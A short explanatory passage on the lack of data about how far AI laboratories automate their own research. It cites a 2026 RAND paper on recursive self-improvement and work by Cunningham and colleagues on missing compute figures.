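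Better data would help answer this question more than a better model of self-improvement would. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing goes to experiments directed by AI, or how many improvements come from AI's own ideas. They also found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing laboratories spend on running AI models as researchers, data they would need to work out how fast research effort is growing.
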